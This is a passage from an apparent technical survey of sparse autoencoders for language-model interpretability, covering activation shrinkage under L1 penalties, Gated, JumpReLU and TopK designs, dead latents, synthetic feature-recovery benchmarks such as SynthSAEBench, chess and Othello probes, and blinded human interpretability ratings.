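|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 → 0.977 | 0.0159 → 0.0154 | 93.8 → 78.8 |
| 2 | 0.868 → 0.948 | 0.0270 → 0.0257 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
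| 3 | 0.845 → 0.931 | 0.0431 → 0.0379 | 85.3 → 75.2 |
| 4 | 0.861 → 0.923 | 0.0507 → 0.0454 | 85.1 → 75.7 |
| 5 | 0.868 → 0.929 | 0.0645 → 0.0582 | 67.6 → 61.8 |
| 6 | 0.995 → 1.001 | 0.1167 → 0.1024 | 73.2 → 61.3 |

On average, squared error fell by 8.8%, and the gap in perplexity between the spliced and untouched models narrowed by 24%. Continuing to train the original SAE with its original loss lowered the error by only 0.2%, so the extra training alone does not explain the gain. Layer 6 had the largest relative improvement, a 12% drop in error, even though its reconstructions were already almost the right length. Some of its latents may have been too weak and others too strong, or the gain may have come from changes in the decoder's directions.

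The formula for one feature predicts that weak features need the largest multipliers and that frequency does not matter. Wright and Sharkey checked both predictions in layer 5. Latents with weaker activations did grow by larger factors (the correlation with log strength was −0.71), but so did latents that fired more often (0.79), and this second relationship remained after they controlled for strength. The absolute growth was almost unrelated to strength, as the formula predicts, but still correlated with frequency.

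They considered whether encoder noise could explain the link between a latent's frequency and its multiplier, since accidental overlap with other features should account for a larger share of a rare latent's firings. But adjusting the decoder cannot repair a noisy encoder, so they did not expect this noise to affect the multipliers. The link remains unexplained. Weak, frequent latents also changed direction more than others during fine-tuning, so their multipliers may reflect more than shrinkage.

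Adjusting only the multipliers lowered reconstruction error by 6% and narrowed the perplexity gap by 16%. Every latent kept its direction and fired on exactly the same inputs, so any explanation of what the latents respond to would have been as accurate as before. Reconstruction error therefore partly measures calibration, meaning how accurately the latents' activations match the strength of what they detect, so two SAEs that have found the same features can get different scores.

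The share of the error that comes from calibration varies widely. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network with 32 features in 8 dimensions, then kept the same latents active and refitted their strengths. Refitting closed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap and raised its activations by 22.5%, while a TopK SAE's activations changed by only 0.05%. In Pythia-70m, the multipliers removed only 6% of the error, so most of it must have other sources, although one multiplier per latent is also a cruder correction than Bal's.

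### Separating shrinkage from missing content

The length ratio overstates shrinkage, because a reconstruction that leaves something out is usually shorter than the original. Suppose an activation is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the SAE has a latent only for the first coordinate. Its best output is (4, 0), which has length 4. The ratio is 0.8 even though the latent fires at the right strength.

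To measure shrinkage separately, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias γ. It is the single number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

A value of 1 means no overall rescaling would help, and a value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. For the output (4, 0), γ is 16/16 = 1. If the latent fired at 3.5 instead, γ would be 12.25/14 = 0.875.

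When γ equals 1, the numerator and denominator are equal, and expanding the squared error gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

An unbiased but imperfect SAE must produce outputs smaller than its inputs, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of the Gated SAE paper. For example, if the squared error is 19% of the activations' mean squared length, the typical output is 90% (√0.81) as long as the typical input. Some of the shortfall in Pythia-70m was therefore probably missing content, which would also explain why the ratios in the first five layers stayed below 1 after fine-tuning.

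γ has a blind spot of its own. If a feature is too weak to fire its latent, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, so it affects neither the numerator nor the denominator (leaving aside any overlap with other features). In the example with a shortfall of 0.512, a feature of strength 5 gives a γ of 0.90, and γ stays at 0.90 however many features of strength 0.5 have vanished. Strong activations also dominate the average because the formula squares them.

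### The Gated SAE

An ordinary encoder does two jobs with one set of numbers, since it detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. The Gated SAE therefore computes a separate gate value π for each latent:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

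The first factor is 1 for latents with a positive gate value and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two factors latent by latent. Both parts use the same encoder directions to avoid doubling the size of the encoder. They differ only in a multiplier and an offset for each latent, so a Gated SAE has two more parameters per latent than an ordinary one.

Training is harder than the design suggests. The gate jumps from 0 to 1, so it provides no gradient, and a penalty on its output would not teach it anything. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the positive gate values instead, and add a third term to the loss:

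$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x))\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x))\rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x)))\rVert_2^2$$

The third term requires the gate values to give a good reconstruction too, so they have to track the features. The decoder in this term is "frozen", meaning that the term cannot change it. Together, the last two terms are the ordinary L1 loss applied to the gate, so the gate values shrink as usual. This does little harm, because the SAE uses only their signs and takes the strengths from the other part of the encoder, which the penalty does not touch directly. Because the gate values still shrink, a feature weaker than λ/2 should still fail to open its gate, so the design corrects the strengths of the features it detects but does not recover the weakest ones.

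Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on the one-layer model GELU-1L and on the larger Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In GELU-1L, γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs at every sparsity. For ordinary SAEs it was below 1 and fell further as the L1 coefficient rose. In the layer 20 residual stream of Gemma-7B, with L0 near 10, the ordinary SAE had a γ of 0.77 and recovered 91.9% of the loss, while the Gated SAE had a γ of 1.00 and recovered 96.7%.

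The Gemma-7B results also include a few runs with γ far above 1, up to 2.18 for an ordinary SAE and 2.56 for a Gated one. Shrinkage cannot explain these reconstructions, which were much too large, so other training failures can also affect γ. A single run with γ near 1 may still have shrinkage that a second fault has offset.

### How much of the gain comes from removing shrinkage

Gated SAEs have better trade-off curves than ordinary ones, but this could be due entirely to better calibration. To test this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained L1 SAEs for GELU-1L and learned a new multiplier and offset for the strength of each latent. This control, which they call "rescale and shift", has the same form as a Gated SAE but can improve only the estimated strengths. The offset is needed because shrinkage subtracts a roughly constant amount, which a multiplier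 alone cannot restore for both weak and strong activations.

The control removed the shrinkage, but loss recovered improved only a little, and most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. Gated training must therefore also have produced encoder or decoder directions that reconstruct better. But people who rated the latents without knowing which design they came from found the two designs about equally interpretable.

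A second test evaluated the decoders without their encoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an iterative algorithm, gradient pursuit, to choose the active directions and their strengths for each activation, so shrinkage or a badly aimed encoder could not affect the result. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most sparsity levels. But the best ordinary dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was nearly as good as the best Gated one, from an SAE with a much lower L0. Much of the Gated SAE's advantage on the usual curve may therefore come from its encoder and from keeping a good dictionary at low L0.

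The same test showed that a heavy penalty damages the dictionary. Decoders from ordinary SAEs with an L0 near 100 beat decoders from those with an L0 near 10 at almost every sparsity, even when the algorithm could use only about 10 directions, which is the sparsity the second group was trained for.

### How the penalty bends directions

The L1 penalty is lower when a single latent represents two features that fire together than when each feature has its own latent. Suppose the features have perpendicular unit directions *p* and *q* and always fire together at strength 1. With a latent for each, the activations sum to 2. A single latent along (*p* + *q*)/√2 gives the same reconstruction by firing at √2, about 1.41. The merged activation is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose legs are the two separate activations, so it is smaller than their sum.

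Shrinkage makes the merged latent look even better. The two separate latents each fall short by λ/2, so their total squared error is λ²/2. The merged latent falls short by λ/2 only once, which halves the error to λ²/4. Its L0 is also 1 instead of 2, so it does better on all three scores.

Two features that always occur together are arguably a single feature, but the L1 penalty also favors a combined latent when *p* and *q* sometimes occur separately. An SAE with a spare latent can keep one for each feature and add a third along (*p* + *q*)/√2 for inputs where both occur. The reconstruction is still exact before shrinkage, and the L1 norm for each joint occurrence is 1.41 instead of 2. The dictionary then has three latents for two features, and the latent for *p* does not fire on some inputs that contain *p*, much as in absorption.

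An experiment on the Gated SAE's loss gives some evidence that the L1 penalty affects decoder directions in practice. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder in the loss's third term, so that the penalised gate values could influence its directions, loss recovered fell at a given L0. This evidence is indirect because they measured reconstruction and had no list of true features to compare with. The result for decoders trained at low L0 is also ambiguous, because either the L1 penalty or the limit on active latents could have caused it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that such a limit mixes features even without an L1 penalty.

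### Two opposite distortions of L0

The penalty can make L0 too low by keeping weak features from firing their latents. In the example with a shortfall of 0.512, no feature weaker than 0.512 fires its latent, however clearly the network represents it. The penalty can also make L0 too high, because it hardly discourages faint activations. A latent that fires at 0.05 adds only 0.05 to the L1 sum but adds 1 to L0. Shrinkage itself produces faint activations. In the same example, it reduces a feature of strength 0.55 to 0.04.

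Suppose that on one input 10 latents fire at 5 and 40 others fire at 0.05. The 40 faint latents make up 80% of the L0 of 50, but only 2 of the 52 units in the L1 sum. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, removing the faint ones changes the reconstruction by a squared distance of 40 × 0.05² = 0.1, while the full reconstruction has a squared length of about 250. A researcher who deleted the faint activations would therefore report an L0 of 10 and practically the same error.

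Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary SAEs tend to have many faint activations, and that pruning these after training might close part of the gap to Gated SAEs. An L1 SAE and a TopK SAE that both have an L0 of 50 may therefore differ greatly in how many latents contribute substantially to the reconstruction.

The ReLU causes part of this problem because it uses the same threshold to detect a feature and as the zero point for measuring the feature's strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is present half the time. When the feature is absent, interference from other features produces readings along its direction with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the readings have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

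A ReLU that starts at 0 measures the feature correctly but also fires on half of the inputs without it. One that starts at 1 fires on only 16% of those inputs, but it subtracts 1 from every reading above 1, so a reading of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but turns readings of 1.5 and 2.5 into 1 and 3. JumpReLU avoids this by setting readings below 1 to 0 and leaving the others unchanged. A Gated SAE whose two parts share their directions is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

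### Designs that avoid shrinkage

Removing shrinkage requires a sparsity rule that does not depend on how strongly the active latents fire, as in TopK and BatchTopK. Gao and colleagues explain that TopK needs no L1 penalty, so there is no penalty to reduce by lowering an activation. The same is true of BatchTopK.

Researchers usually train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient. Suppose each active latent adds a fixed penalty κ to the loss. A latent aligned with a feature of strength *g* can either fire at *g* and add κ, or stay silent and leave a squared error of *g*². Firing gives the lower loss when *g* is greater than √κ, so the penalty still removes weaker features but doesn't shrink the activations of stronger ones.

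Other faults remain in SAEs trained without an L1 penalty. Merging two features that always fire together into one latent lowers L0 from 2 to 1, which lets a TopK SAE activate another latent. BatchTopK SAEs also show absorption, and they mix features when L0 is too low.

### Feature starvation

TopK and its relatives can also leave many latents dead. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature starvation and argue that, in L1 training, it has the same root cause as shrinkage. A ReLU's gradient is zero when its input is negative, so a latent that is inactive on every example receives no gradient that could reactivate it. Chaudhry and colleagues try to explain why training makes so many latents inactive in the first place.

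Chaudhry and colleagues argue that latents can die when their directions are very similar. Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions and both are active. If the activation moves by 0.1 along the line between the tips of the two directions, the ideal strength of one latent rises by 0.07 and that of the other falls by 0.07. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, a movement of the same size changes each strength by 0.7. The best L1 solution therefore becomes very sensitive to small changes in the input as directions become more alike. A single-layer encoder cannot reproduce such abrupt changes unless its weights become very large. They argue that training instead pushes the inputs of the unstable latents below zero. They prove results about the sensitivity of the ideal solution, but argue only informally that this sensitivity leads to dead latents.

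Similar directions also worsen shrinkage, because keeping near-duplicates from firing together requires a larger penalty. In Pythia-70m, Chaudhry and colleagues found that an L1 SAE with an L0 of about 22 lost up to 25% of the activations' magnitude. This figure includes missing content as well as shrinkage, because they compared the overall size of the outputs with that of the inputs.

Their remedy adds a small penalty on the squares of the activations, which limits the sensitivity, and gives each latent its own L1 coefficient. Their formula gives latents with high average activity a coefficient as low as a hundredth of the standard one, and latents with low average activity up to ten times the standard. Since the shortfall is proportional to the coefficient, this nearly removes shrinkage for the most active latents, but a rare feature may need to be ten times as strong to appear at all.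 It is unclear why the method works, because Chaudhry and colleagues contradict this formula when they attribute the lower number of dead latents to heavier penalties on frequently active ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 128, their method left 39% of latents dead, compared with 80% for TopK. This comparison favours their method because they trained TopK without the extra loss term that usually revives dead latents. Even without that term, TopK had fewer dead latents than their method in Pythia-70m at an L0 of about 16, 2.3% against 6.6%. Gao and colleagues, who used such a term, had only 7% dead in a much larger autoencoder.

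Their method did not eliminate shrinkage either. In Pythia-70m, at an L0 of about 128, its outputs were 0.876 times the size of the inputs, and its explained variance was 0.854. An SAE with that explained variance but no shrinkage should have a ratio of roughly √0.854, or 0.92. The TopK SAE had an explained variance of 0.904 and a ratio of 0.954, almost exactly the 0.951 that the same calculation predicts.

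In both models, TopK explained more variance than Chaudhry and colleagues' method at every sparsity they compared directly. In Llama 3.1 8B at an L0 of about 128, TopK explained 66% of the variance and their method explained 47%, even though about twice as many of TopK's latents were dead.

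## Experiments where the true features are known

TopK SAEs explained more variance than the alternative in the comparisons above, but nobody knows the true features of Pythia or Llama, so we can't tell whether the latents match them. Researchers can avoid this problem by training an SAE on synthetic activations. They choose the feature directions and how often each feature fires, generate activations from these, and compare what the SAE learned with the features they chose.

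### Building the activations

The usual recipe starts with *N* unit vectors in *d* dimensions. The directions are normally random, and *N* is larger than *d*, so they overlap as in superposition. For each input, the researcher decides which features fire, draws a strength for each, and adds them up:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, *b<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it fires and 0 if not, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is its strength. The SAE receives only *x*. In the simplest version, each feature fires independently with a fixed probability, and these probabilities add up to the true L0. If 3,200 features each fire on one input in 160, an average of 20 are active.

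The earlier experiments on absorption and on the choice of L0 used this method, but with at most 50 features, all with perpendicular directions. The larger experiments below add superposition, and some also add correlations and hierarchies.

### Scoring the match

The simplest recovery score matches each true feature to the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with it. Researchers then average these similarities or count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.8. But one latent can be the closest match for several features, so the score can count the same latent more than once.

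The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by pairing features and latents one to one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow it from independent component analysis, an older family of methods for separating mixed signals. For two dictionaries with directions *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>*, they define it as

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

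where *n* is the size of the smaller dictionary and *M* ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Suppose three features and three latents have these absolute cosine similarities:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Feature 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The nearest matches are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8, but latent A is the nearest match for both feature 1 and feature 2. Pairing feature 1 with A leaves B for feature 2, and the total is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.9. Pairing feature 1 with B and feature 2 with A gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3. This is the highest total of the six possible pairings, so the MCC is 2.3/3, or about 0.77. For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

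The two scores often follow similar trends. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares pairs of SAEs trained on the same language model and reports very similar trends for both scores, with the nearest-match average slightly higher.

Calculating uniqueness from the same table means finding the feature closest to each latent. Latents A and B are both closest to feature 1, and C is closest to feature 3. The three latents track only two different features, so uniqueness is 2/3, or 0.67.

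An MCC is hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents. The TopK SAE reached an MCC of 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63. But in only 8 dimensions, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score about 0.6 when paired as closely as possible, so the standard SAE may have recovered almost nothing. Chance scores are much lower in hundreds of dimensions.

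None of these scores measures whether a latent fires at the right times. For that, researchers treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

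If a feature is active on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 120, including 80 where the feature is active, the latent's precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.73.

A latent can match a feature's direction perfectly and still never fire when that feature is present. Bal tested this in the toy network with 8 dimensions, which represented 22 features well. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features had a matching latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, that never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, two features still had this problem. This happens partly because the similarity score uses an absolute value. Networks sometimes store two features in opposite directions, so a latent along one of them matches both perfectly, but its encoder responds to only one.

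### Good reconstruction with few features recovered

Bal's toy network also shows that an SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still recover few of the true features. A TopK SAE with 13 active latents had an error of 0.0003 and recovered 11% of the features. One with four active latents had about 34 times the error and recovered all of them. On average, only about one of the 22 features was active on an input, so the first SAE had far more active latents than it needed. An L1 SAE with about 15 active latents had ten times the error of the first SAE but recovered about as many features, 15%.

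In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. They used 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have at least that many latents per dimension. Earlier synthetic studies typically used about two. In one version of the test, every feature fired on one input in 160. In the other, the rates ranged from about one in 16 to one in 316,000, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs. About 20 features were active per input in both versions. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

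With equal rates, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

A dictionary can reach an explained variance of 0.67 here without containing any of the true features, because it has so many directions in so few dimensions. If we take 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, pick the 20 closest to an activation and fit their strengths, they account for roughly two thirds of the activation's squared length.

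When features had long-tailed firing rates, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka SAEs recovered somewhat more of the moderately frequent features but missed some of the most common ones. The most frequent 7% to 9% of features produce between 50% and 60% of all firings, so an SAE that finds only those already captures most of what explained variance measures.

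Song and colleagues measured a similar preference for common features. They divided 800 features into 10 groups that differed in frequency and trained TopK SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many.

It is unclear why TopK did so much better than BatchTopK, which differs only in letting the number of active latents vary between inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The true number of active features also varied between inputs, typically from about 16 to 24 in the equal-rate version, so a closer match to the data does not explain TopK's advantage.

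Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless regard TopK's lead as an artifact of the simple setup, because TopK SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on tests with a language model. This is weak evidence against TopK, because those tests do not measure how many true features an SAE recovers, and they themselves argue that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

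### SynthSAEBench

Synthetic studies have been hard to compare because each used its own small model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) propose a standard model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They draw correlated, normally distributed numbers, one for each feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds its threshold. A threshold of 0.25 makes a feature fire on 40% of inputs, and a threshold of 3.29 makes it fire on one input in 2,000.

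Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent fires more strongly. On average, 34 features are active on each input.

The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. MCC covers only the 4,096 features matched to a latent, so the other 12,288 features do not lower the SAE's score.

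Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs of each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 even though they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell in between and were almost equal. For every design, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Researchers had already seen most of these patterns in language models, which is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations in relevant ways.

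A Matryoshka SAE had the best F1 of any SAE, about 0.88. Linear probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the same activations, with the correct labels, averaged 0.974. The comparison is not quite even, because the probes covered the 4,096 most common features and used a firing threshold tuned for each one, while an SAE latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. But the probes show that a single direction is enough to detect these features almost perfectly, so the SAE's errors are not due to information missing from the activations.

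In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher let Anthropic's model Claude run experiments on the benchmark largely by itself. Claude's changes raised MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 and F1 to 0.97, above the earlier figure of 0.88. One change was to start training with a high L0 and lower it gradually, which fits the earlier finding that an SAE recovers from a high initial L0 but not from a low one. However, the researcher suspects that many of the gains are specific to this one synthetic model, and plans to test the new SAE on variants with different correlations and firing rates.

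Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and got a different ranking. Recovery here is the average nearest cosine similarity:

| | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
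| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different recovery scores and training procedures; Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, modified the loss of their Matryoshka SAEs to revive dead latents. Neither ranking is secure until someone tests the effects of these differences separately.

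Korznikov and colleagues take their results as further evidence that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. The absolute scores support this, since a BatchTopK SAE explained 80% of the variance with a recovery of 0.32. But the four designs rank in the same order on both scores at an L0 of 20, and in nearly the same order at 100. In this test, the design with the lowest reconstruction error also recovered the features best.

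### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well and recovers poorly

Researchers had good reason to expect a more powerful encoder to help. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that a single-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse combination of features when features outnumber dimensions, even where a slower algorithm could. The inputs to the encoder's nonlinearity have only as many independent dimensions as the activation does, and applying a simple function to each input separately cannot undo all the overlaps between features. The paper also reports that more expressive encoders produced more interpretable latents on GPT-2 activations.

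Matching Pursuit is more expressive than an ordinary encoder because it subtracts each latent's contribution from the activation before choosing the next, which keeps latents with similar directions from both firing for the same part of the activation. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once from the original activation, so both may fire, and the reconstruction then includes that part twice.

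Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of superposition by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell.

They conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs overfit the accidental overlaps between features. A rough calculation shows how such overlaps can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary contains 4,096 random directions, none of them a true feature. In 1,536 dimensions, the direction closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, and subtracting its contribution removes less than 1% of the activation's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.22 and the subtraction removes about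 5%. Matching Pursuit can repeat this step on the remainder 25 times, so wrong directions reduce the error much more when there are fewer dimensions, and the SAE gains less from learning the true features.

This might explain why simple encoders have been hard to beat, but stronger encoders won't necessarily overfit. One of Claude's changes to the SAE was an encoder modelled on an iterative sparse-coding algorithm, and with all the changes combined, the SAE recovered the features better.

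### When L1 SAEs did best

The standard L1 SAE generally did poorly on SynthSAEBench, but it had the best MCC of all five designs when feature strengths varied widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the standard deviation of each feature's strength from 0.5 to 10, while the means stayed between 4 and 5. They do not know why L1 SAEs did best at the high end of that range.

More variable firing strengths raised MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE design. Very strong firings make a feature's direction stand out, but weak ones are hard to tell from interference. The scoring may exaggerate the fall in F1, because the benchmark replaces negative strengths with zero. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the nominal firings have zero strength. They still count as firings under the paper's definition, although no SAE could detect them.

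### Board games

Some networks fall between synthetic activations and ordinary language models because researchers partly know what they represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one for chess and one for Othello. Neither model is given the board position, but linear probes can read the position of nearly every piece from the activations, so a good dictionary should contain something corresponding to "there is a knight on f3".

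They listed 768 such properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. Their first measure, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{t,\,i} F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ above threshold } t;\ g)$$

*G* is the list of properties, and *t* is a fraction of the latent's maximum activation. A score of 1 requires a perfect detector for every property.

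The second measure, board reconstruction, gives credit when several latents together detect a property. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues found every latent that signals a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents fired, and computed the F1 score of the predicted board. Suppose four latents fire only when there is a knight on f3, each in a different quarter of those positions. Each has an F1 of only 0.4, so coverage is low, but together they identify every such knight.

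These were the best scores for piece positions:

| | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the SAEs captured most of the board but often split it into features that differ from the listed properties. This is not necessarily an error, because researchers chose the properties and the network may represent a common arrangement of several pieces as one feature. The high probe scores show that each property can be read from the activations, but not that the network has a separate feature for it.

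Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual metrics, loss recovered and L0, but the larger ones did better on both board measures. The SAEs in this study had ReLU or Gated encoders and predate BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, so its scores are weak evidence about current designs. The study is now mainly of interest as an early attempt to grade SAEs against a fixed list of things a real network was known to represent.

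### What a failure on synthetic data implies

Every feature in these synthetic datasets is a single direction whose contribution adds to the others, which may not be true of some features in language models. The number of features, their correlations and the shape of the hierarchy are also guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and warn that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to simulate. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) has already changed the original settings by including SAEs with all 16,384 latents and removing the link between the strengths of parent and child features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) relies on the same synthetic features to check other benchmarks, so errors in these guesses could carry over to its results.

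Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs assume linear features, so a dataset built with linear features gives them the most favorable conditions. An SAE design that fails there has little chance of working on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues make the same argument about their dataset of independent features, and add that a more realistic setting could only be harder.

The argument works only if the synthetic case is easier in every relevant respect, and Korznikov and colleagues' case may not be. A standard result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is that the number of dimensions must exceed some constant times *K* log(*N*/*K*), where *K* of *N* features are active. Their data has 20 of 3,200 features active, which makes *K* log(*N*/*K*) about 102 even before multiplying by the constant, and the activations have 100 dimensions.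 Even an algorithm that knew the true dictionary might often be unable to tell which features were present. In SynthSAEBench, *K* log(*N*/*K*) is 210 and the activations have 768 dimensions. Realism also did not always make recovery harder, since BatchTopK recovered more features when their activation rates were long-tailed than when they were equal.

SynthSAEBench may also have more interference than large language models. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Even ten trillion features would overlap less in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions. The benchmark's SAEs are also deliberately narrow, which encourages hedging in any SAE design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this part of the problem to solve,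 because they expect SAEs for language models to be too narrow as well.

When SAEs do badly on language models, their defenders can say that the features there are not really linear. The synthetic results weaken this defence by showing that SAEs can fail in similar ways when every feature is linear, so nonlinear features are not needed to explain the failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and argue that the SAEs themselves, rather than the assumption of linearity, are the main limit on performance. Their data cannot establish that for language models, where both could be at fault.

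## Judging whether latents have a single meaning

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they often judge a latent by whether the texts that activate it have something in common. A latent that fires only on the names of months is easier to accept as a feature than one that fires on months, semicolons and recipes. People can judge a few hundred latents this way, but researchers use language models for dictionaries with thousands or millions of latents.

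### Human ratings

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in a blinded comparison that Gated and ordinary SAEs are about equally interpretable. Raters looked at texts on which a latent fired, especially those where it fired most strongly, and wrote down an explanation if they could find one. They marked whether the latent was interpretable with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The latents came in random order, and the raters did not know which SAE, layer or part of the network they came from. However, because of a debugging problem, they rated the latents from Gemma-7B's attention layers separately.

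Each rater saw latents of both designs from the same place in the same model, which gave 171 matched pairs. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). A test of whether Gated latents were more interpretable gave a p-value of 0.06 overall, 0.15 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.13 for Gemma-7B.

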